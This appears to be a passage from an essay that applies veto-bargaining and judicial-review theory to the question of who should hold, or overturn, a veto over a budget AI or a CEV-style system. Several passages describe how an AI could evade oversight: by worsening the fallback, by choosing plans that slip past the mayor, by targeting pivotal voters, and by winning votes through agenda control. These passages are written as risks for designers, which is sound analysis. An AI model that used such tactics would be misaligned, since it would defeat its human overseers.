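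In the city, 0 might stand for $20 million of bus spending and 1 for $40 million. The mayor would like $26 million, the AI proposes $32 million, and the mayor signs. Without the veto, the AI would have spent $40 million, so the veto has cut spending by $8 million, yet the mayor is no happier than if spending had stayed the same. A mayor who could amend the proposal would have got $26 million.

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule. If the status quo q lies below the holder's ideal p, and p lies below the AI's ideal c, the AI proposes c or 2p − q, whichever is smaller. If the status quo lies between p and c, the AI can't move it, because any change the AI likes makes the holder worse off.

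The formula shows why a bad fallback helps the proposer. With the status quo at −0.2 the AI can get 0.8, and at −0.4 it gets everything it wants. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, though they admitted this looked perverse. If the fallback is no tax and so no school, officials can get almost any budget approved. In Oregon the fallback depended on what a district happened to spend in 1916, raised by 6% a year, so sixty years later that amount could still determine how much its school board could ask for.

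In their model, the proposer cannot affect the fallback. An AI that already runs the city might be able to. It could put off road repairs until keeping last year's budget would leave the roads unusable, and then the mayor would accept a plan he would have refused a year earlier. The fallback needs to be one that the AI cannot affect.

The model also implies that a veto is useful only to someone who wants less change than the AI does. If the mayor's ideal were 1.2, the AI would propose 1, and the mayor would accept it because anything he could get by vetoing it would be worse for him. Cameron and McCarty cite a study of US spending bills that found this pattern, with the veto giving presidents a good deal of power to cut budgets and much less to raise them.

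### What the AI knows about the veto-holder

An AI that is unsure what the holder will accept has to be more careful. Suppose it thinks the mayor is either strict, with an ideal of 0.3, or lenient, with an ideal of 0.45. A strict mayor accepts anything up to 0.6, and a lenient one accepts anything up to 0.9. If the AI proposes 0.6, either mayor accepts, and it ends up 0.4 from its own ideal. If it proposes 0.9, it ends up 0.1 away with a lenient mayor, but a strict one vetoes the proposal and leaves it 1 away. Proposing 0.9 therefore brings the AI closer to its ideal on average only if the chance of a strict mayor is below one in three.

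When the AI plays safe and proposes 0.6, a lenient mayor does well, because 0.6 is only 0.15 from what that mayor wants. The mayor gains only because the AI can't predict the mayor perfectly. If it could, it would have proposed 0.9.

A veto holder also gains nothing by holding out if the AI can predict their preferences perfectly. Cameron and McCarty report a proof that when a proposer knows exactly what the holder wants, the holder gets the same offer after every refusal. City C's mayor, who rejected drafts until one suited, could do better only because the drafts varied at random. If the AI is uncertain about what the mayor wants, a refusal can make the mayor look strict and bring a better offer, so even a lenient mayor may veto an acceptable plan.

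Real people might reject offers that the model predicts they would accept. In laboratory "ultimatum games", one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers even though refusing costs them money. A mayor who sees that the AI has worked out the least he will accept may veto the plan out of resentment, and an AI that expected this would offer him somewhat more.

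An AI that selects plans for their chance of approval is a worse problem than one that drives a hard bargain. If it drafts a thousand budgets and submits the one most likely to win approval, it will tend to pick one whose faults the mayor overlooks. The earlier figure, in which he stopped 80% of harmful plans, was based on the assumption that nobody had chosen those plans for their ability to get past him. With an AI choosing them that way, the figure could fall towards zero even if his judgement stayed the same.

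In his 2010 online comment favouring a veto for donors, Yudkowsky added that the extrapolation would need an amendment so that it "didn't deliberately try to sneak just over the veto barrier". Arbital's later procedure partly does this by removing people's worries about the coming check before it works out what they want.

Suppose the AI ignores the veto when choosing its proposal. It proposes 1, which is 0.7 from the mayor's ideal, and the mayor vetoes it. If the AI was right about what residents want, they have lost the compromise at 0.6. But the mayor has seen what the AI was aiming for, whereas an adaptive AI would propose 0.6 whether its aim was 1 or 50. That information is very useful before a launch, when the purpose of the veto is to find out whether the AI is faulty. It is less useful in a recurring annual dispute about buses, where a plan adjusted toward the mayor's ideal is usually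 just a compromise.

A review committee's verdict is useful even if an AI can predict it. Some people consider the verdict redundant because a committee is a physical system, so an AI that predicts such systems well can work out the committee's answer and treat it as feedback without convening anyone. A real meeting would then teach the AI very little, but comparing the real verdict with the AI's prediction is the obvious way for people to check whether the AI predicts accurately. The committee can also stop a plan when the AI has predicted wrongly, or has predicted correctly and intends to go ahead anyway.

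### Why the number of vetoes says little

In the simplest version of the model, the holder never uses the veto, because the AI knows what the holder will refuse and does not propose it. The veto still moves the outcome from 1 to 0.6. Cameron and McCarty conclude that one cannot infer how strong a veto is from how often its holder uses it.

The American record fits this fairly well. According to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*, presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Under those conditions presidents also threatened vetoes constantly, and Congress often rewrote bills in response. When Congress passed a vetoed bill again, it had usually moved the bill towards the president's position.

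The full effect is hard to measure because every president has had the veto, so nobody can observe what Congress would have passed without it. A city could measure the effect better by asking the AI, before the mayor sees a plan, for the plan it would have made if no veto existed. The city could seal that version and compare the two later. This works only if the AI answers honestly.

Vetoes can also become more frequent because the proposer wants them. In a "blame game", Congress sends the president a popular bill it knows he will veto, to make voters think he is extreme. Cameron reports that major vetoes under divided government lowered presidents' approval ratings between 1956 and 1992. A company that wanted to end the mayor's veto could have its AI propose free bus travel every year just before the election, with a flaw that only the mayor had time to find.

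### The pivotal voter

Now suppose an assembly of 100 members can overturn the mayor's veto with 67 votes, and the members' ideals are spread evenly along the line, from 0.01 for member 1 to 1.00 for member 100. To move policy up from 0, the AI can most easily win the votes of members 34 to 100. Member 34, whose ideal is 0.34, is the hardest of these to win. She will accept anything up to 0.68, and so will everyone above her. The AI can therefore propose 0.68, and the assembly will pass it even if the mayor vetoes it.

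Political scientists call member 34 the pivotal voter. In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel argues that the important vote in American lawmaking is the one that makes it possible to override a veto or end a filibuster, in which a minority of senators prolongs debate to prevent a vote. A bare majority is often not enough, so successful bills usually have support from both parties.

The table shows what the AI would propose under different thresholds, with the status quo at 0 and the AI's ideal at 1.

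| Votes needed to override | Pivotal member's ideal | Proposal if the mayor's ideal is 0.3 | Proposal if the mayor's ideal is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override possible | – | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 75 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 67 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a two-thirds rule, it hardly matters who the mayor is. The override slightly weakens a mayor at 0.3 and removes most of the power to resist from a mayor at 0.1, because the AI bargains with member 34 instead. An override therefore mainly protects against an eccentric or corrupt veto holder. With a bare majority, the AI gets everything it wants and the veto has no effect.

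The override threshold also determines which policies nobody can change. Suppose the AI's ideal is 0.50, in the middle of the assembly, the mayor's is 0.10, and the status quo is 0.40. The AI would like to raise it, but the mayor objects, and the 60 members with ideals above 0.40 are too few to override him. Any status quo between 0.34 and 0.50 is frozen in the same way. With a 75-vote threshold the frozen range runs from 0.26 to 0.50, and with an absolute veto it runs from 0.10 to 0.50. In Congress, the filibuster freezes a further range, which is one reason Krehbiel expects gridlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

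A wide frozen range is useful if the AI's estimates vary from one survey to the next, because small swings in the answers won't change policy. But if the AI has already moved policy to a bad place inside the range, the range does harm by keeping it there.

These models leave out a great deal. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that his and Romer's model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Cameron found that the distance between the president's views and those of Congress explains the number of vetoes very poorly, though it should explain it well. The share of House seats held by the opposing party explains it much better. The models predict the direction in which a proposer will move reasonably well, but they predict how far poorly.

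### The price of agreement

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, offers a way to choose the best threshold, which the arithmetic of pivots does not. Any collective decision can harm people who voted against it, and this harm shrinks as the required share of votes rises, because fewer people can be outvoted. But a higher share also takes more time and bargaining to reach, especially near unanimity, where each remaining opponent can demand concessions for giving in. The best threshold is the one that minimizes the combined burden of harm and bargaining.

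For the city, the figures might look like this, in millions of dollars a year.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Cost to the outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if plans do the outvoted twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 60 | 38 | 14 | 52 | 90 |
| 67 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 75 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 78 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The best threshold in the first case is 67, and doubling the harm raises it to 75. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to want different rules for different kinds of decision. A city might let 60 members restore a vetoed bus timetable but require 75 for a plan that moves people out of their homes.

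Their account overlooks the harm a veto can do by blocking action. It puts harm to the outvoted at zero under unanimity, because no action can be taken without everyone's consent. If the vetoed plan was a clinic, the second column leaves out the people who die without it. Including them would lower the best threshold.

If AI tools like the Habermas Machine make agreement easier to reach, a city could reasonably set a higher threshold for overturning a veto. But the AI whose plan is in dispute shouldn't mediate.

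### What override thresholds have done in practice

The American convention of 1787 twice changed the majority Congress would need to override a president's veto. The delegates chose two-thirds in June, raised it to three-quarters on 15 August at Hugh Williamson's suggestion, and returned to two-thirds on 12 September after Williamson decided the higher figure gave the president too much power. Gouverneur Morris thought the difference was small, because it would amount to two senators and about five representatives in the first Congress. Elbridge Gerry thought those votes mattered a great deal. He warned that under a three-quarters rule, a few senators hoping for jobs from the president could help him block good laws. The motion to return to two-thirds passed by six states to four, with one divided.

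By January 2026, U.S. presidents had issued 2,599 vetoes, and Congress had overridden 112 of them, or about 4%. The total combines the 2,597 vetoes before Donald Trump's second term, as counted on the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*, with two more in December 2025.

That figure makes the two-thirds rule look harder to meet than it is. Over a thousand of the vetoes were "pocket" vetoes, which a president can use after Congress has adjourned and which Congress cannot override. Without them, the override rate is about 7%. Many of the rest were vetoes of trivial bills, such as pensions for single individuals, that nobody tried to override. In Cameron's post-war figures, Congress tried to override about half of the ordinary vetoes and succeeded in about 45% of its attempts.

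The override rate also varies with politics, even when the threshold stays the same. The Brookings (2024) table of vetoes shows that Congress overrode none of the 28 ordinary vetoes between 1961 and 1968, when one party held both the presidency and Congress. In 1975 and 1976, when Gerald Ford faced a large opposing majority, Congress overrode 8 of 32.

Trump's two vetoes in December 2025 fit poorly with the theory of the pivotal voter. One bill would have helped finish a water pipeline in Colorado, and the other would have enlarged a tribal reservation in Florida. Both had passed unanimously, so an override should have been easy. The House voted 248–177 to override the first veto and 236–188 to override the second (NOTUS, *Dozens Of House Republicans Break With Trump*, 2026). Those votes, at 58% and 56%, would have fallen short of even a three-fifths threshold.

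The bills had not changed between the votes, but members now had to defy their party's president to support them. Large numbers of Republicans switched sides, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*. Gerry's warning about senators who hope for jobs applies more broadly here, because an override vote is a judgement on the plan only if the people voting do not depend on the person who vetoed it.

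Kentucky has a much lower threshold, a majority of all the members of each house. The Kentucky Legislature's *Vetoed* (2025) lists 24 bills that the governor rejected outright in that year's session, and the legislature overrode him on every one. The low threshold was only part of the reason, because Republicans held about four-fifths of the seats and could probably have overridden the Democratic governor under a two-thirds rule too.

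Poland, which once let any deputy veto anything, now requires three-fifths of the deputies voting to override a presidential veto, with at least half of the Sejm's 460 members present. Karol Nawrocki became president in August 2025 with the support of the main opposition party and soon began vetoing the government's bills. The governing coalition had won 248 seats in 2023, about 54%. In December 2025 it tried to override his veto of a law regulating crypto-assets, but the vote was 243 to 192, 18 votes short. As long as the opposition sides with the president, the coalition effectively cannot override his vetoes.

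Argentina's threshold is higher, at two-thirds of the votes in each house, but Congress overrode President Javier Milei three times in 2025. In September it restored a law on support for disabled people, with a Senate vote of 63 to 7, and in October it restored laws on university funding and children's hospitals. Before that, Congress had not overridden a president in over twenty years. Milei's party held only a small share of the seats, so he could rely on few legislators to uphold his vetoes.

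Nobody could meet the three-fifths rule in Warsaw, so it protected the veto more than the two-thirds rule did in Buenos Aires. A designer who doesn't know how the votes will divide can't set the strength of a veto by choosing a threshold. If one bloc holds 54% of an assembly, it can override any veto alone when the threshold is 53%, but at 60% it needs some of its opponents' votes.

After Congress overrode Milei's vetoes, his government published the laws as required but suspended them until Congress said where the money would come from. Overriding a veto on an AI's plan could fail in the same way if the mayor controlled the payments or the computers. Whoever can override the veto also needs a way to make the AI carry out that plan, but should not gain the power to make it do anything else.

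### Who should overturn a veto on an AI?

In all these countries, the body that wrote the bill can vote on it again after a veto. A value-aggregating AI writes its own proposals, and letting it reconsider one would take little time or money. Because it aggregates the values of millions of residents, one might think its second answer should outweigh a single mayor's veto.

But a rerun on the same survey answers can only repeat the first result. In the earlier case where a false stop did little harm, about 14% of the plans the mayor vetoed were harmful. If the AI confirms a vetoed plan by rerunning the same answers, the chance that the plan is harmful is still about 14%.

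A separate body's vote, by comparison, is worth having because it could go either way. If the body approves 90% of good plans and 20% of harmful ones, and makes its mistakes independently, its approval of the vetoed plan lowers the chance of harm to about 3.5%, while its rejection raises the chance to about 57%.

A rerun can be made partly independent of the first run, and each way of doing so tests for a different fault. Running the same system with different random settings shows whether the first answer was a fluke. A new survey can expose invented residents, unless whoever invented them tampers with that survey too. Another developer's AI might catch a faulty method, although two models trained on similar data may share their errors. If any of these reruns gives a very different budget, the city learns that something is unstable. It would make sense to let a rerun uphold a veto but never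 overturn one. The contributors' vote in Arbital's procedure has the same limitation, because the AI also predicts that vote.

An elected assembly is more independent. Its members have their own sources of information, can question the mayor and the AI's operators, and can lose their seats. But they can also be loyal to the mayor, as the House was to Trump. The AI will also know who the members are, and if 60 support a plan and an override needs 67, it has to persuade only seven people. Cameron reports that members of Congress who switch sides on overrides tend to be those near the pivot, as one would expect if someone were targeting them.

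An AI that is allowed to keep making new proposals can get its way through a series of votes as well as by persuasion. Suppose three districts receive $10 million each, their three representatives decide by majority, and the AI wants to spend the whole $30 million on a stadium. It first offers A and B a dollar more than they have and takes everything from C. Then it offers A and C a dollar more and takes everything from B. Finally, it offers B and C a dollar more and takes everything from A. Each proposal wins two votes to one, and the stadium ends up with nearly all the money.

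*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single proposer can get its favourite outcome even when the representatives foresee what it will do. This holds under any voting rule that gives no voter a veto, as long as the proposer can respond to each vote, can attach payments to its proposals, and has enough rounds before a fixed deadline (three are enough under majority voting).

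This is a serious objection to overrides, because a veto that two-thirds of an assembly can overturn is no longer a veto in this sense. The AI could use public money to win the votes it needs to override the mayor. To prevent this, the assembly could vote once, on exactly the plan that the mayor refused. It could also take amendments from its own members, so that the AI is not the only proposer. Ali and colleagues note that the proposer has much less power in other models, where bargaining has no deadline, but a city has to pass its budget by some date.

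A citizens' assembly, chosen by lottery from the population, avoids some of these problems. Nobody in it owes the mayor a job or wants to be re-elected. If the city holds the lottery after the veto, the AI cannot have tailored its plan to a known pivotal member. The members can also spend several weekends on one plan, which few voters would do.

However, chance matters more in a small body. If 70% of residents would support a plan after hearing the arguments, a random assembly of 100 would fall short of 67 votes about 22% of the time. If only 60% would support it, the assembly would reach 67 about 9% of the time. A larger assembly would make fewer such errors. Members also depend heavily on whoever briefs them, so they would lose much of their independence if the budget AI wrote the briefing or summarised their discussions.

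A referendum asks everyone, so it has no sampling error, and bribing enough voters to change the result is very hard. If the AI works from a survey, a referendum is also the most direct test of whether it understood the answers. But voters still face the choice Romer and Rosenthal described between a single proposal and the fallback, and the AI can shape the proposal to suit the pivotal voter. Lupia (1992) assumes that voters know the status quo better than a new alternative and rely on endorsements they find credible. He asks when this reliance gets the majority what it wants, and when it instead helps an organised minority that controls the agenda. Much would depend on whether the public treated the AI's own recommendation as a credible endorsement.

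A referendum has a deeper limitation for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because it records only what people want now. If a large majority votes against the AI's plan, voters still face the Last Judge's problem of telling whether the AI is faulty or has correctly predicted wishes they don't yet have. A large vote in favour is easier to interpret, because the AI's prediction then matches people's present wishes and only the mayor disagrees.

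## Can a few people rightly overrule values gathered from everyone?

Even a veto-holder who stops many harmful plans might have no right to do so. If an AI has combined the wishes of a million residents, they may reasonably ask why a mayor's opinion should outweigh theirs. Legal scholars have long debated a similar question about judicial review, the power of judges to set aside or criticise laws an elected legislature has passed.

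Under strong-form review, as in the United States, a court can refuse to apply a law, and the legislature cannot reverse the decision by an ordinary vote. Under weak-form review, a court can find that a law violates rights, but the legislature makes the final decision.

### Bickel's objection

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the law professor Alexander Bickel named the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". When the US Supreme Court strikes down an Act of Congress, unelected judges overrule representatives whom voters chose and can remove. Congress can then only start the slow process of amending the Constitution or wait until new judges take a different view.

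Bickel still supported judicial review, because he thought that legislators under pressure attend to immediate results and that judges have the time and distance to defend a society's lasting principles. He also valued a court's freedom to avoid a question. Upholding a law lends it some of the court's standing, so judges with doubts may do better to turn the case away on technical grounds. A Last Judge cannot avoid the question, because silence counts as a refusal and a "yes" will look like an endorsement of whatever the AI does next.

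Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) reverses the roles in Bickel's account. Bickel objected to a court overruling living people's representatives by claiming to know the people's deeper principles. In CEV, the AI acts on its prediction of people's deeper wishes, and the Last Judge might side with the living. A veto on CEV could therefore be more democratic, in Bickel's sense, if living people would reject the plan.

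### Waldron's case against strong-form review

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, went further than Bickel and argued that some societies should not have strong-form review at all. His argument applies to a society that meets four conditions:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, including a legislature that all adults can vote for.
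2. Its courts work reasonably well too.
3. Most of its people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. People who share that commitment disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights require.

People disagree in this way about abortion and limits on campaign spending. Somebody has to settle these disagreements, and Waldron asks who is more likely to reach the right answer and whose way of deciding shows more respect for the people bound by the decision.

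Defenders of courts say judges reach better answers because they see how a law affects a real person, work from a written list of rights, and explain their decisions. Waldron doubts all three advantages. By the time a case reaches the highest court, the person who brought it may be little more than a symbol of a general question. A written list can draw judges into arguing about its wording instead of the right itself. The reasons judges publish often concern precedent and the court's own authority. He contrasts *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision, with debates in the British House of Commons in the 1960s. *Roe* has only a few paragraphs on the central moral questions, while members of the Commons argued about them at length.

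Waldron concludes that nobody can show that courts generally get better results than legislatures. But he finds the reasons based on how each body decides "quite one-sided" in favor of legislatures. A citizen who loses in the legislature had a vote for her representative that counted as much as anyone else's. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, so if she loses in court by five to four, she can ask why those five people should count for so much more than she does.

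Majorities can still oppress people. To identify when this happens, Waldron separates those who vote for a measure from those who benefit from it. Suppose 60 of 100 residents vote to ban headscarves in public jobs. If some Muslims vote for the ban and many non-Muslims vote against it, the vote probably reflects a real disagreement about rights. If the voters on each side are also the people who gain or lose from the ban, the majority may be using its numbers against the minority. Where a majority has no concern for a minority's rights, the third condition fails and Waldron's argument no longer applies, though he does not assume that courts would then do better.

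### Judges as referees

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely agreed that judges have no special authority over values, but he thought they could properly judge whether the political contest was fair. He argued that a court should act when people in power block the normal means of removing them, or when a majority persistently shuts out a minority. He compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when one team gains an unfair advantage but not when the "wrong" team scores.

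A mayor who followed Ely would look mainly at how the budget AI reached its answer. If a bus company had invented residents to raise bus spending to $35 million, the mayor could veto the budget, but would have to accept it if real residents wanted to spend that much. This power is modest and fairly easy to defend, but the mayor needs access to the survey data to use it.

Ely's approach would be much harder for a Last Judge to apply, because the judge sees a predicted future and learns little about how the AI arrived at it. A judge using this approach might also miss a disaster that follows from rules that seem fair. Bostrom's imaginary parliament gave every view its share of delegates, and such a judge might have approved it before anyone noticed that the cruellest 1% could take control.

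Critics of Ely replied that nobody can decide what makes a process fair without relying on values. A footnote by Revel and Pénigaud shows how this would arise with an AI. Seven people rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If the option with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If each first place earns two points and each second place one, B wins with nine points to A's eight. Both rules seem fair, so a referee who wants B can get it just by objecting to the first rule.

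### The case for one more veto

In a 2008 reply to Waldron, Richard Fallon made what he called an "uneasy" case for judicial review. He thought that violating a right is usually worse than protecting it too much, so it makes sense to let both courts and legislatures block a law that may violate rights, even if courts are no wiser than legislatures. Criminal trials rest on similar reasoning, since they let some guilty people go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones. The same reasoning applied in the budget model when a missed harm was far worse than a false stop.

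Waldron's fourth condition suggests an answer, because people who disagree about rights in good faith often see a right on each side. In such cases, a mistaken decision may violate a right whether the court strikes down the law or upholds it. A court that strikes down a limit on campaign spending protects the donors' freedom of speech, but it may also deny other citizens an equal say. In 1905 the US Supreme Court struck down a New York limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract, and the bakers lost a protection they also had reason to call a right.

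Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, objects to both men. He doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for saying which decisions about rights are correct, and he thinks that without such grounds, arguments about good outcomes become arguments about who should decide. *In Defense of Judicial Review* takes the opposite view, arguing that anyone committed to rights has to show that the loss of democratic legitimacy outweighs any gain from better decisions, and that showing courts are less democratic is not enough.

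For an AI, the answer depends on the type of mistake. A budget that closes every fire station is wrong by almost anyone's standard, and so is a future in which everyone is dead. Fallon's argument is strong in these cases, because nobody has a right to such an outcome and wrongly stopping the AI would have to do great harm to be as bad. If the dispute is over whether to take a family's land for a clinic, both the family and the patients have rights, and an extra veto would favour whichever side wanted nothing to happen.

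### How long can a court resist?

Unelected judges are less worrying if they rarely resist the public for long. In 1957, the political scientist Robert Dahl examined the US Supreme Court's record and found that it seldom held out against a lasting national majority. A president could expect to appoint a new justice about every 22 months, so the Court's views soon moved towards those of the politicians who chose the justices.

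The Court could still cause long delays. In 1918 it struck down a federal law against child labour, and in 1922 it struck down a tax with the same purpose. It accepted a federal ban only in 1941, when the children of 1918 were already adults.

Dahl's finding reassures those who fear that a court will rule over the people, but it should worry anyone who relies on a court to protect an unpopular minority. The same would be true of a board with a veto over an AI. If it had nine members and lost one every 22 months, whoever chose the replacements could appoint a majority in just over nine years. The board would gradually come to share the views of whoever made the appointments, whether that was the company that runs the AI or the residents.

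A Last Judge decides only once, so the residents can't wait for a more sympathetic Judge to replace this one. A frightened minority also can't count on this Judge to be sympathetic.

### Do Waldron's assumptions hold for an AI?

Waldron was defending elected legislatures. The table applies his four conditions to the city's budget AI and to CEV.

| Waldron's condition | The budget AI | CEV |
|---|---|---|
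| Working democratic institutions | The city has an elected council, but nobody elected the AI | The AI predicts people's wishes without holding an election |
| Working courts | Residents can still sue the city, but the mayor is not a court | A court could rule against a superintelligence but might be unable to enforce the ruling |
| General commitment to rights | Residents may have it, but the AI may count it as one preference among many | Extrapolated people may have it, but Yudkowsky chose not to add a bill of rights |
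| Good-faith disagreement | Residents disagree in good faith, but a gap between the mayor and the AI may come from a software fault | A gap between the Judge and the AI may come from a fault or from the Judge's own prejudices |

The first condition matters most. An election counts everyone equally, but it also lets candidates argue in public, opponents offer alternatives, and voters remove a government they regret choosing. People who fill in a survey answer questions that someone else wrote, and they can't vote the AI out if they dislike what it does with their answers. So the AI can't give the losing citizen the reply that an elected legislature can.

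Waldron also limited his argument to the review of legislation, not of decisions by government agencies. If a council puts an AI in charge of the budget, the AI resembles an agency, because it has only the authority that elected officials delegated to it. Courts often stop agencies from acting, and few people consider that undemocratic. But if the council debates the AI's budget and votes it into law, a mayor who blocks it is overruling elected representatives, and Waldron's objection applies fully.

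When these conditions fail, an objection to the veto is removed, but no particular person gains a right to hold it. Residents can still ask why the mayor's view should count for more than theirs. An elected mayor can reply that they chose the mayor and can choose another. A Last Judge whom the programmers appointed can't say this, and would have to argue that the danger was too great to leave unchecked.

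### Does a veto on an AI defy the people?

Bickel's objection has force only if what a judge blocks really expresses what people want. Revel and Pénigaud give reasons to doubt that any AI can provide such an expression. They call an AI's account of what a group wants a "reasonable representation". It is not arbitrary, because it responds to real changes in opinion, but it is an interpretation of those opinions and can be wrong.

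They do not think better technology would find one true answer, because the same rankings can produce different winners, as with the seven people and three options. People also answer differently under different conditions. A secret vote shields them from pressure, while a public vote makes them answerable for their choices, so the two may produce different results, and it isn't obvious which reflects the people's real will. Finally, political theorists have never agreed on what a general will would be.

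If this is right, a mayor who vetoes the AI's budget contradicts one interpretation of the residents' wishes. The residents themselves can still object, protest, or elect another mayor.

Revel and Pénigaud think that a system that supposedly matches the people's will perfectly is more dangerous than one that visibly falls short. If a government could claim a perfect match, its opponents would seem to be resisting their own will, and the government could silence them in the people's name. CEV is especially open to this abuse because its supporters could dismiss any objection by saying the objector would agree after more thought. A veto prevents the AI's answer from counting as final.

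But the mayor is also a fallible representative, who may have won office with 45% of the vote, and doubts about the AI don't make the mayor's reading of the residents any better. Those doubts also shrink when residents agree strongly. If 95% of them put a new clinic first among five projects, every common voting rule will choose the clinic, and a mayor who blocks it is defying the residents in any ordinary sense.

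Revel and Pénigaud draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described democratic politics as running on two tracks. People explore problems informally, in cafés, unions and newspapers, and then parliaments and courts turn the resulting opinions into binding decisions that they must justify in public. Revel and Pénigaud place AI summaries on the informal track, so they would let an AI guide a decision but not make one.

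### Objecting without blocking: the UK Human Rights Act

Weak-form review is meant to keep the advantages of having judges review laws without giving them the last word. Under the UK's Human Rights Act, in force since October 2000, the higher courts can issue a "declaration of incompatibility" when they cannot read an Act of Parliament in a way that respects the rights protected by the Human Rights Act. The law stays in force, even against the person who won the case, and Parliament decides what to do.

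In December 2004 Britain's highest court declared that a law allowing indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with their rights. The ruling did not require the government to release anyone, and several men stayed in prison for the next three months. In March 2005 Parliament replaced the law with restrictions that applied to British citizens as well as foreigners.

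British courts made a little over 40 declarations in the Act's first twenty years. Higher courts overturned around ten on appeal, and the government changed the law, or was planning to, in nearly all the other cases. So the judges usually got their way, even though they had no power to block anything.

There were exceptions. In 2007 a Scottish court issued a declaration against the ban on voting by convicted prisoners. Four years later the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban, and the government eventually settled the matter by letting a small number of prisoners vote.

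Britain's high rate of compliance is partly due to outside pressure. Someone who wins only a declaration can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the UK under international law. A mayor who could only declare the AI's budget unjust would have no such court to support the complaint, and might get much less attention.

### Canada's section 33

Canada starts from strong-form review but lets legislatures opt out. Its courts can strike down laws that breach the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. But under section 33, the notwithstanding clause, Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and expression, legal rights such as protection from arbitrary detention, and equality rights. The declaration expires after five years at most, but the legislature can renew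 it.

*The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024) describes the clause as a compromise that made agreement on the Charter possible in 1981. Some provinces did not want judges to have the final say. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let the clause cover fundamental freedoms only if each use would expire. The five-year limit is meant to let voters judge the government at an election before it can renew an override, according to the Canadian Press' *An explainer on the notwithstanding clause and how governments have used it* (2026).

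Many of those involved expected governments to use it rarely. Paul Weiler, a law professor at the time, gave the best argument for it. A government that defied the courts over a popular Charter would suffer politically, so it would defy them only when confident of wide support. He thought that on those rare occasions legislators were more likely to be right than judges.

Weiler pictured a legislature answering a court after reading its decision. But Quebec, which had refused to sign the 1981 agreement, put the clause into every law it passed from 1982 to 1985, so nobody had to consider which rights a particular law might breach, or why. The Department of Justice Canada's *Charterpedia* (1999), an official guide that the department still updates, explains that the Supreme Court accepted this blanket wording in 1988. A legislature must name the sections of the Charter it wants to set aside,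 but it need not say which parts of its law might offend them or justify its choice. The Court set one limit, that an override could not apply retroactively.

In that 1988 case the Court also ruled that Quebec could not ban languages other than French from commercial signs. The province used section 33 to keep requiring French-only signs outside shops, while allowing bilingual ones inside. Brosseau and Dodsworth describe this as the first override made in direct response to a Supreme Court decision. When the override expired in 1993, Quebec allowed other languages on outdoor signs as long as French was "markedly predominant", and did not use section 33 again to protect the new rule.

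Legislatures then almost stopped using the clause. By one count, they invoked it once between 2002 and 2017, but 12 times from 2018 to 2026, out of 26 uses in all. Five provinces account for the 12 recent uses. Ontario used it in 2022 to stop education workers from striking, and later repealed the law. Saskatchewan used it in 2023 to require parental consent when pupils under 16 want to change their names or pronouns at school. In October 2025, Alberta used it to order about 51,000 striking teachers back to work. The federal government has never invoked it.

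These laws dealt with some of the most divisive issues in Canadian politics, so the expectation of rare and uncontroversial use was wrong. The political backlash that Weiler relied on may be weak when the people who lose their rights are few or unpopular.

### The Bill 21 ruling of November 2026

The most important case concerns Quebec's Bill 21, a 2019 law that bars teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec says the law keeps religion separate from the state. Opponents say it forces people, particularly Muslim women, to choose between their faith and their careers. The province attached the section 33 override from the start, before any court had ruled, and renewed it in 2024 (Percival, 2026, *Canada’s Supreme Court upholds muslim headscarf ban in landmark ruling*).

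On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada left most of Quebec's secularism law in force. The court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) records that six of the seven judges thought Quebec had used its override powers validly. CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner's view that a legislature needs no pressing aim, earlier court ruling or other justification to use the override in section 33.

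The closest vote on the law's survival concerned section 28 of the Charter, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women. The judges held, by four votes to three, that section 28 does not prevent a legislature from using the override in section 33. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, calls this a serious mistake. An early draft of the Charter would have allowed legislatures to override section 28, but the drafters removed that wording after feminist groups campaigned against it.

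All seven judges agreed to strike down one small part, which stopped members of Quebec's legislature from covering their faces while carrying out their duties. That part breached the democratic rights in section 3 of the Charter, which the override does not cover. The Charter therefore follows something close to Ely's principle. Legislatures can set aside freedom of religion for five years at a time, but not the right to vote or stand for office, because voters need those rights to punish a legislature that misuses the override.

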